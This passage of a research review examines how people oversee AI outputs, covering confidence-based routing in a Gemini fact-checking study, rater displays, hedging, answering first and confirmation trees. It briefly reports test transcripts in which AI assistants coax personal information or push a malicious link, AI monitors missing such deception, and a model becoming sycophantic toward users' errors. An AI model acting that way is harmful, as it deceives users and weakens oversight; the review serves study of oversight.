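Raters checked sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labeled each of the 1,918 sentences in the test set, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on examples written by human fact-checkers. It breaks a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains whether they support each claim, and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. For example, given a sentence that calls strawberries a good source of vitamin C, the assistant finds one page saying that adults need 40 mg a day and another saying that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg, and rates the sentence accurate. A program checks that each quotation matches the search results word for word, so the assistant can't invent quotations, though it can still pick unhelpful ones.

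The assistant's confidence score is the agreement among the repeated runs described earlier. On average, about 33 of the 50 runs for each sentence passed the format check. The assistant rated every test sentence either "accurate" or "inaccurate", so at least half of the runs that passed always agreed, and the score ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers found the score fairly well calibrated.

### Sending uncertain sentences to people

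For confidence-based routing, Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used people's ratings for the rest. In the first wave of the study, 475 people recruited online rated the test set without AI help. Each sentence had five or six ratings on average, and the researchers used the majority rating. The first row of the table follows from the other two rows.

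| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Raters right (majority vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 62% or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The raters were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences where it was unsure. Combining the raters' and the AI's judgments gave 89.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The gain is probably a little exaggerated, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

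Routing also accepts the AI's confident mistakes automatically. By these figures, the AI was wrong about 236 sentences, and its confidence was above 62% on about 125 of them. Routing directs raters' effort well, since they see 47% of the errors while reviewing only 15% of the sentences. But the other errors never reach a rater, so changing the rater's screen can't help with them.

### Ten versions of the rater's screen

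In the second wave, the researchers compared ten conditions with different raters in each. They built the displays from five parts of the assistant's output:

- Search results: the AI's queries and a short extract from each page it found.
- Evidence: the quotations it selected, with links.
- Reasoning: the separate claims and an explanation of whether the evidence supported each.
- Verdict: "accurate" or "inaccurate".
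- Confidence: a level with a rounded percentage, such as "low (65%)".

Of the ten groups of raters, one had no help, one saw only search results, and one saw search results and evidence. Six saw different combinations that included the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence. The tenth saw two full outputs without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate, similar to the paired arguments in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. The researchers told all assisted raters that the AI could be wrong and repeated the warning on the screen.

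Only the display of search results and evidence significantly improved raters' accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. (The paper also reports the unassisted figure as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits its separate results for right and wrong verdicts.) When the AI's hidden verdict was right, evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, raters scored 64.0% with evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did no measurable harm. This may be because the AI sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from accurate quotations, and raters who never saw that conclusion could avoid the error.

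Raters who saw only search results scored 68.7%, so the AI's selection of quotations may have been the useful part. The paired arguments produced the lowest accuracy, 64.9%, although the difference from no help could be due to chance. They led to little over-reliance, but raters also rejected more correct verdicts. The arguments had about twice as much text as the next longest display, and some raters may have stopped reading.

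It is less clear that evidence alone beats the other displays. It was significantly better than the verdict with confidence (p = 0.043) and the paired arguments (p = 0.003), but not significantly better than any of the others. The researchers also compared nine displays with the unassisted group, and the result for evidence (p = 0.023) would not remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

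A financial incentive did not solve the problem. In an additional experiment, Jain and colleagues doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from about 61% to 67%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were still significantly less accurate on those sentences than unassisted raters.

### The effect of practice

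The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw search results and evidence, so they could use majority votes. Those votes were right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which brought the combined accuracy of people and AI to 91.3%, up from 89.3% with unassisted raters.

This comparison probably overstates the value of the evidence. The unassisted ratings came from the first wave, while the new experiment was open to everyone who had taken part before. The third wave is a fairer comparison because the researchers ran the groups at the same time. By then, unassisted raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full test set. Combined with the AI, they reached 90.3%, and raters with evidence reached 90.5%. Much of the earlier two-point gain may therefore have come from practice.

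The full display of evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence now made individual raters less accurate on the uncertain sentences. Those who saw it were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for unassisted raters (p = 0.004). When people can already judge the sentences well, adopting the AI's opinion is less likely to correct a mistake and more likely to introduce one. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, while the practised unassisted raters were wrong on about a quarter.

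### Whether the confidence score was to blame

The second-wave results suggest, but don't establish, that showing the AI's confidence caused some of the over-reliance. Raters who saw a wrong verdict with its confidence score did significantly worse than unassisted raters (p = 0.042), while those who saw only the verdict did not (p above 0.054). These comparisons don't test whether the two displays differ from each other, and showing the verdict alone could have lowered performance almost as much.

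Jain and colleagues don't report a direct test of the difference, but their appendix gives enough detail for a rough comparison. The table shows how each display changed the log-odds that a rater was right when the AI was wrong. The last column converts these changes into approximate accuracy, starting from 61.5% for unassisted raters.

| What raters saw | Change in log-odds | Approximate accuracy when the AI was wrong |
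|---|---|---|
| Verdict | −0.17 to −0.34 | 53% to 57% |
| Verdict and confidence | −0.36 | 53% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | −0.77 | 43% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | −0.64 | 46% |

The first row is a range because the appendix groups the verdict with other displays. Adding confidence to the verdict lowered accuracy by at most about 4 points, while adding it to the longer display raised accuracy by about 3 points. Both changes are well within what chance could produce.

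The third wave's results were similar. On sentences with confidence of 70% or less, the full display significantly reduced the accuracy of majority votes (a change of −0.40 in log-odds, p = 0.023), while the same display without confidence did not reduce it significantly (−0.24, p = 0.182). Accuracy fell more when confidence was shown, but the difference of 0.16 is smaller than the margin of error on either figure.

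The AI's reasoning is a more likely cause of harm. Raters who saw a wrong verdict with reasoning and evidence were correct about 43% of the time, at least 10 percentage points less often than those who saw the verdict alone. Evidence without reasoning or a verdict did no measurable harm, which suggests that the AI's explanation of its verdict caused the harm.

The study also tested mostly low confidence scores. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the score was never above 62%, so showing it effectively warned raters that the AI was unsure. Raters who heeded the warning should have relied on the AI less. Raters also tended to take longer when the display included a score, which gives no sign that the score discouraged them from checking. A "high (95%)" label on a wrong verdict might have a very different effect, as the misleading labels in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* did on logic puzzles.

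To isolate the effect of confidence, researchers would need to show raters the same evidence and verdict with a high confidence score, a low score and no score, and include enough confident mistakes to compare the three conditions. Without such a test, the fact-checking study is stronger evidence for hiding the AI's reasoning and verdict from raters on uncertain items than for hiding its confidence score.

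### Persuasive explanations and suggested answers

A field experiment on business ideas also suggests that explanations can increase reliance without improving decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw only the AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

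Lane and colleagues found that, across 3,002 decisions, evaluators who had AI help were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when they rejected an idea. Adding rationales increased this agreement, but decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone. Evaluators were more likely to follow a rationale that was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. Rationales also appeared to lead evaluators to reject more of the unconventional ideas that had high potential, and evaluators who reject such an idea may never learn that it was a mistake.

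In the experiment, both groups with AI help made better decisions than the group without it, so the results don't support withholding recommendations. They suggest that evaluators could have done without the rationale, at least for the quality of their decisions.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to extend the fact-checking results to other subjects. They assembled 1,886 questions on factual knowledge, logic, science, long stories and deceptive AI behavior, and compared about 420 people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They then chose questions on which the model's confidence was low and showed another 46 people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. This is milder than showing a single verdict, because the person also sees an alternative answer.

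| Accuracy on uncertain questions | No help | Two suggested answers | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's main answer right | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 |
| AI's main answer wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 |

The first gain was significant (p = 0.006) and the second was not (p = 0.213), but the 12-point gap between them could be chance. The suggestions failed to help people correct the AI when it was wrong. Average accuracy did not fall in those cases, though, so this isn't over-reliance as defined earlier. Xu and colleagues do call it over-reliance, and they note that people adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time even when its main answer was wrong.

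People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. When an interface shows alternatives, one of them may therefore still influence people almost as much as a single verdict would.

### When confidence can't guide the routing

The same experiment shows how much confidence-based routing depends on the task. On Xu and colleagues' 952 test questions, the best routing rule reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The study was far too small to tell whether this 0.4-point gain was real. Even perfect routing would have reached only about 78%, because the AI was wrong and the majority of raters right on only 8.9% of the questions.

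The AI's confidence was a poor guide to whether it had answered those questions correctly. On a mixed set of 191 questions, the best version of its confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well (0.81, where 0.5 is chance). On transcripts in which someone had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, every version tested scored about 0.5, so no confidence threshold could reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. In one set, the AI was highly confident but right only 59.4% of the time.

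This is a particular problem for safety, where developers most want people to catch what an AI monitor misses. In one set of these transcripts, people did catch assistants that were coaxing personal information out of users, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. Routing transcripts by type of threat might therefore work better than routing them by confidence, though this idea is based on a small number of disagreements.

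Some researchers expect people to keep such advantages for years. *Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment* announces a nonprofit founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, with an initial grant of $11 million. It plans to spend its first six months combining people and AI into better judges. But if models keep improving faster than their confidence scores do, the remaining mistakes will be rarer and harder to route to people.

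### When showing the verdict helps

The strongest evidence for showing a verdict comes from legal review. In the United States, a court can enter a default judgment against someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) examined 188 default judgments in Los Angeles debt-collection cases and found that 4% of the cases had major defects that should have prevented the judgment. Court attorneys spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen requirements.

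The researchers built an assistant that reads the case files and reports whether each requirement is met, with an explanation and quotations linked to the original pages. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The students used the assistant for half of the reviews.

Average accuracy was about 88% without the assistant and 94% with it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. Students also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The largest gains came where the evidence was spread over many pages. For example, accuracy in checking the balance of the debt rose from 86% to 95%.

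Students using the assistant sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unassisted students had judged correctly, but they caught most of its mistakes. Following right recommendations prevented more errors than following wrong ones caused. Students didn't become more lenient either. Among the 11 reviews of cases with a defect serious enough to prevent judgment, they rejected 82% with the assistant and 73% without it, a difference of only one review.

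Worledge and colleagues didn't test the quotations without the verdict, so the quotations may have produced most of the gain. Still, the result shows that a visible verdict doesn't always make review worse. Their assistant was right about 93% of the time on its own, and students could check a recommendation by opening the highlighted passage. In contrast, the fact-checkers saw verdicts that were right only 60.5% of the time, because routing had already removed the high-confidence cases.

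The fact-checking results suggest how much this matters. Raters who saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict were right about 88% of the time when the AI was right and 43% when it was wrong (both figures are estimates). With search results and evidence alone, the figures were 79.3% and 64.0%. If the rates stayed the same on other sentences, the two displays would produce equal accuracy when the AI was right a proportion p of the time, where:

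88p + 43(1 − p) = 79.3p + 64(1 − p)

This gives p of about 0.71, above which the display with the verdict is better than evidence alone, and below which it is worse. The true crossover is uncertain because easier sentences would change the rates, but Jain and colleagues found that some other displays beat evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. They still gained nothing by switching displays according to confidence, because the AI was more accurate on those sentences than raters were with any display.

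So the AI's verdict helps reviewers most in cases where human review is least necessary. This makes the verdict more useful in a court, where a person must decide anyway, than in data labeling, where a developer can use the AI's answer directly.

Confidence scores can also help reviewers, as the calibrated probabilities did in Agarwal and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment. They help much less once routing has removed the confident items, because the remaining scores are all low and vary little.

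### What each policy requires

A developer who shows raters the AI's verdict and confidence needs the AI to be right on most of the items the raters see, and its confidence scores to be calibrated on those items. Raters also need a quick way to check the verdict. The developer should measure the false acceptance rate as well as overall accuracy.

Showing only evidence takes raters longer. Every display in the fact-checking study made people slower than unassisted raters, and the displays with search results or evidence were among the slowest. Showing only evidence also gives the AI control over what people look at. In another of Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones and passed the uncertain ones to people. In one transcript, an AI tutor discussing gardening with a user tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model wrote ten questions about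 topics such as weeds and groundcover, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. This method got none of the uncertain deception questions right. Evidence-only review can fail in the same way if the AI searches for the wrong thing, so raters need to be able to search for themselves.

Hiding the verdict can also make majority votes more useful, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most raters have adopted from the AI. In the third wave of the fact-checking study, using majority votes instead of individual ratings raised the best combined accuracy from 89.9% to 90.7% when raters saw evidence alone, but only from 89.0% to 89.2% when they saw the full display. The difference is about a dozen sentences, so this is weak support.

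The third policy is to use confidence for routing but hide it, along with the verdict, from the rater. This keeps most of the value of a calibrated score without giving the rater an answer to copy. Hiding the score after routing made almost no difference to accuracy in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, so it seems to do little harm.

This works only if the score separates right answers from wrong ones on the specific task. The developer should choose the threshold using different items from those used to measure the result. Someone also has to check a random sample of the items above the threshold, because that is where the confident mistakes are. If the sampled items go to the same raters unmarked, the raters can't assume that the AI was unsure about everything they see.

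It may be better to tell raters that the AI has passed a case to them, but not show them its prediction. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested different messages with data from a real conservation project and found that people judged more accurately with this approach. They could infer from the message that the AI's confidence was low, but not which answer it favored.

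*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI that gave clinicians some of its predictions for a case and withheld others. Withholding reduced the overall harm from automation bias, but clinicians missed more conditions. The researchers suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction to mean that the AI had found nothing. The problem appeared only among clinicians who were new to AI. A fact-checker who sees no verdict is unlikely to make this mistake, because they still have to label the sentence. The risk is greater when raters look for several kinds of error at once, and in that case the screen should show which ones the AI has left for them to judge.

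## Other remedies: calibrated wording, first judgments and separate votes

A developer can't always hide the AI's verdict, because a chatbot's answer or a coding agent's report is often the output under review. The developer can still change how sure the output sounds, when the reviewer sees it and how the reviewer's vote counts, or try to make reviewers more careful. Ideally, a remedy would lower the false acceptance rate without making reviewers reject more correct answers.

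### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Hedges help a reviewer most when they appear mainly in answers that are likely to be wrong. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, use particular phrases for particular levels of confidence. The models answered 11 sets of questions and were told to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when unsure. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, the researchers sampled more answers to the same question and counted how many did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these estimates for each phrase.

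If a model wrote "probably" at 60% confidence and "I'm fairly sure" at 85%, readers could learn what it meant by each phrase, even if they used the words differently themselves. But the models' average confidence was similar across phrases, although their confidence in individual sentences varied widely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of the phrase averages within a set of questions was only about 8% of their mean. If the mean were 80%, a typical phrase would be about 6 points away from it, compared with about 13 points for GPT-5.

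The phrases also changed meaning between tasks. When Liu and Cohan used GPT-5's average confidence for a phrase to predict its confidence in new sentences, the predictions were off by 11 points on the same kind of question and 26 points on other kinds. Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across tasks, but largely because unhedged sentences kept a similar rank. Without those sentences, the correlation between rankings for one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader may therefore learn something from the presence of a hedge but little from its wording.

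Some phrases are misleading. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists phrases GPT-4o used on science questions, where the mean probability was 71% for "I think" but only 65% for "I'm confident". GPT-4o is an older model, but most readers would expect the opposite order from any model.

Instructions and extra training can improve models' hedging. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, trained a small model on people's ratings of hedged sentences to score how confident a sentence sounds. They used it to compare models' ordinary answers with the answers they gave when told to hedge if unsure. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For each training question, they sampled ten answers, measured how much these differed in meaning, and trained Qwen3-8B on sentences that expressed more doubt when the answers differed more.

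| Model and change | Test | Calibration error (points) | Separation of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, told to hedge | SimpleQA | 54.2 → 19.6 | 0.62 → 0.82 |
| GPT-5, told to hedge | SimpleQA | 47.1 → 46.7 | 0.50 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | SimpleQA | 77.8 → 75.5 | 0.48 → 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | NQ-Open | 44.0 → 28.4 | 0.50 → 0.73 |

Both tests consist of short factual questions, and a separation of 0.5 is no better than chance. The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4's wording much more informative but barely changed GPT-5's, so a developer can't assume a prompt that works for one model will work for another. The fine-tuning helped much more on one test than on the other. Where it worked, the model's wording became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The reward corrections described earlier had not made stated confidence better at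 this.

A model may also describe a risk well without conveying how reliable the estimate is. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated estimates of risks such as floods and cancer. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and another for how uncertain the estimate was. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. Giving the models the correct summary numbers didn't help, which suggests that the difficulty was in choosing the words.

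The test may understate how well the models perform. The score drops when a model leaves some phrases unused, but even the least certain estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so there was good reason not to use "completely uncertain". When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured uncertainty by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. A clinician who reads that cancer is "likely" may therefore get a fair description of the risk but a poor description of how reliable that estimate is.

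### How readers interpret hedges

Even if a model hedged consistently, readers would still need to understand its hedges as intended. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked ten people in each of seven languages how confident an AI seemed in a series of hedged answers. For each answer, people gave the lowest and highest probability they thought the wording could mean. These ranges averaged 22 to 29 points wide, depending on the language. Japanese speakers gave lower probabilities to the most confident phrases than speakers of other languages, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher ones to the least confident phrases.

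Disagreement among ordinary readers is probably greater than these figures suggest, because the researchers excluded people whose readings of very confident or very doubtful phrases were far from what they expected. That left only seven to ten people per language, so some of the differences between languages may reflect the individuals who took part.

Terranova and colleagues then compared the confidence that people would read into models' answers with the models' actual accuracy. In a check on open-ended questions, the two differed by 49 points on average. On multiple-choice questions, the percentages that models stated were even less well calibrated than their hedges. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

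Models and their readers may also attach different probabilities to the same words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank probability words in much the same order as people but assign them higher values. If a model chose its words by those values, a reader would take "likely" to mean a lower probability than the model had assigned to it.

The effect on reviewers depends on which turns the AI hedges. At the acceptance rates in the experiment with an AI partner described earlier, 100 hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty would stop people from accepting about 11 wrong turns but make them reject about 12 more correct ones. That could be a good trade where accepting a mistake would do serious harm.

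Showing the model's probabilities has a similar drawback. In one experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 80 students answered ten logic questions from the US law school admission test. Each student saw ChatGPT-5's answers, four of which were wrong, in one of four versions.

| What students saw | Right AI answers accepted | Student right when AI wrong |
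|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who saw probabilities corrected somewhat more of the AI's mistakes than those who saw only answers, but they also accepted fewer of its correct answers. One reason may be that the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. With only 20 students per version, these differences could also be due to chance.

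The AI's explanation helped in both respects, whereas the fact-checkers in the previous section did worse on the AI's mistakes when they saw its reasoning. A likely reason is that a student can check a logical argument against the question itself, while a fact-checker may need another source. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites supporting evidence from five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. Cohen and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations on visual puzzles, where a written explanation is harder to match to the picture.

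### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's answer, without changing the AI's wording. They then have to think about the problem themselves, and they know when the AI disagrees with them. For example, if an AI confidently says the Belphins are aliens, a reviewer who has already decided they are robots has a reason to reread the passage.

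Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested first judgments as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", ways to interrupt a quick decision and make people think. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. In one design, people chose first and could revise after seeing a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and explanation at once, and one of these groups also saw a percentage whenever the AI was unsure.

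The forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but did not eliminate it. This result covers the designs as a group, so it doesn't show how much answering first contributed. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the designs may be least helpful to the reviewers most inclined to accept an answer without checking.

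Later results are less encouraging. According to *AI Watchdog*, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Reviewers may also avoid the extra work. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a warning that users of consumer products typically abandon systems that demand more mental effort, even when the effort improves their decisions. Paid raters can't easily abandon the system, but they could enter a careless first answer to get to the AI's.

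A first answer also gives the reviewer an opinion to defend. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI's answer. In the 206 cases where the two answers differed, students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. The sample is small, and every student answered first, so the experiment can't show whether answering first made them more or less likely to follow the AI.

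Confidence made students resist the AI whether it was right or wrong. This is sensible if confident students were right more often, but it also means that a reviewer who is sure of a wrong answer will tend to keep it. The dermatologists described earlier did this, as did many people in the ten datasets Berger and colleagues analyzed.

The AI should not see the reviewer's first answer. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied people who discussed a ranking task with a language model. When people's mistakes entered the conversation, the model gave worse advice and people's final rankings were worse too. A reviewer who types a wrong answer into the chat could get confident-sounding support for it and mistake that for independent confirmation.

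### Separate votes and a tiebreaker

The AI's confidence can't influence a reviewer who never sees its answer. Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", which collects the human and AI judgments separately:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI judges the same case.
2. If the two agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without seeing the AI's answer, and that judgment decides it.

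The researchers tested the method on more than 41,000 judgments from earlier experiments, which had asked questions with two possible answers on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and news headlines. They applied the three steps to every possible pair of people who had worked without AI, and compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice.

The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. It used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Some of the gain may come from the second person's work, since each advised person worked alone. Comparing the tree with two advised people would show how much of the gain comes from keeping the judgments separate.

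The tree was accurate overall but has a serious weakness for oversight. It was correct 10.4 percentage points more often than advised people when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, the tree was correct 11.9 points less often than advised people and 17.2 points less often than people without AI. Because there were only two possible answers, each of these errors meant accepting the AI's wrong answer, so the tree raised the false acceptance rate even though nobody had seen how confident the AI was.

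The reason is that a wrong AI answer needs the support of only one of the two people. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, independently of the other and of the AI. The first person wrongly agrees with the AI 30% of the time, which ends the review. In the other 70% of cases, the second person wrongly sides with the AI 30% of the time. The false acceptance rate is:

0.30 + (0.70 × 0.30) = 0.51

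| Rule | Wrong AI answers accepted | Right AI answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides alone | 30% | 70% |
| Confirmation tree | 51% | 91% |
| Accept only if both people agree with the AI | 9% | 49% |

Even a perfect tiebreaker could only bring the tree's false acceptance rate down to 30%, because cases where the first person makes the same mistake as the AI never reach the tiebreaker. In practice, the same cases often mislead everyone. When the first person had correctly disagreed with a wrong AI, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Requiring both people to agree with the AI prevents far more wrong acceptances but rejects about half of the right answers.

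In the five datasets where the same people had worked with and without AI, the tree beat AI advice when the tiebreaker was an average or strong performer, but not when the tiebreaker was weak. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the role to senior staff, who would then see only the disputed cases. The tree also did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations on the hotel-review task, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, which is close to guessing, so a second vote added little.

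Under this method, nobody has to resist a persuasive answer, but each person has to judge the case unaided, so it is practical for deciding whether a headline is true and much less practical for reviewing a long program or a report on weeks of an agent's work. The people in the datasets also didn't know their judgments would go into a tree. Reviewers who know that someone else will settle disagreements may try less hard.

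### Warnings, lessons and incentives

Warning reviewers takes little effort and requires no change to the AI, but a general warning may not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a news item from a German research center, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. Participants classified images with advice from an AI whose quality the researchers lowered as the experiment went on. Telling people to be skeptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

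Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson on ChatGPT. They gave 36 Estonian high-school students eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of which were wrong. Before starting, 19 of the students spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT.

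| Group | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 55.9% | 19.1% |
| Full lesson | 48.7% | 36.8% |

Students who read the lesson accepted wrong solutions less often, but this difference could easily be due to chance. They also rejected right solutions more often, and that difference was statistically significant. They felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations. The lesson may therefore have made them warier without helping them find mistakes. Students who took longer to decide likewise accepted fewer wrong solutions but rejected more right ones.

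Students rejected a wrong solution 69 times, but in 47 of those cases they then chose another wrong answer. Rejection is enough for a rater who only has to mark an output as wrong, but a doctor or programmer usually has to find something better.

Other warnings and lessons have worked. Puppart and Aru cite two experiments that reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, one with a reminder to verify the AI's information and the other with a five-minute text. They also cite a brief warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data, which reduced over-reliance. Unlike advice to be skeptical, a warning like that identifies which answers to doubt, and a reminder to verify gives people something specific to do.

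More substantial teaching may also help. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy program helped students better regulate their use of a language model in a science task. Training by Koyuturk and colleagues improved the AI's advice by making it copy people's mistaken rankings less often, though those mistakes still affected its answers. But the earlier trial of physicians showed that wrong advice can mislead people even after a 20-hour course.

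Paying people to be accurate has limits too. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately chose a model that usually got the questions wrong. Paying for accuracy raised the share of right answers among people using the AI from 9% to 16%, but people without the AI got 27% right. A bonus can encourage reviewers to check an answer, but they still need a way to check it.

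### Comparing the costs

Two of these remedies can be compared using the earlier batch of 1,000 outputs, of which 810 were right and 190 wrong. If reviewers responded to the short lesson as the Estonian students did, they would accept about 14 fewer wrong outputs and reject about 140 more right ones. The lesson would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output did at least roughly ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the confirmation tree replaced AI advice, about 84 more right outputs and 23 more wrong ones would be accepted. That would be an improvement unless accepting a wrong output was more than about 3.7 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

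These figures are rough, because people may behave differently when an AI makes fewer mistakes or the task changes. But they show that neither remedy is a simple fix for false acceptance, because the lesson mostly makes people reject more answers and the tree makes it easier for any AI answer to pass. First answers are harder to compare in this way, because a fair comparison needs a group that sees the same AI answers without answering first.

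The AI's explanations of the law-school questions came closest to the ideal, since students accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. The explanations gave people material they could check for themselves, as did the evidence shown to fact-checkers without a verdict. A warning provides no such material, so it can help only when reviewers already have a way to check the answer.
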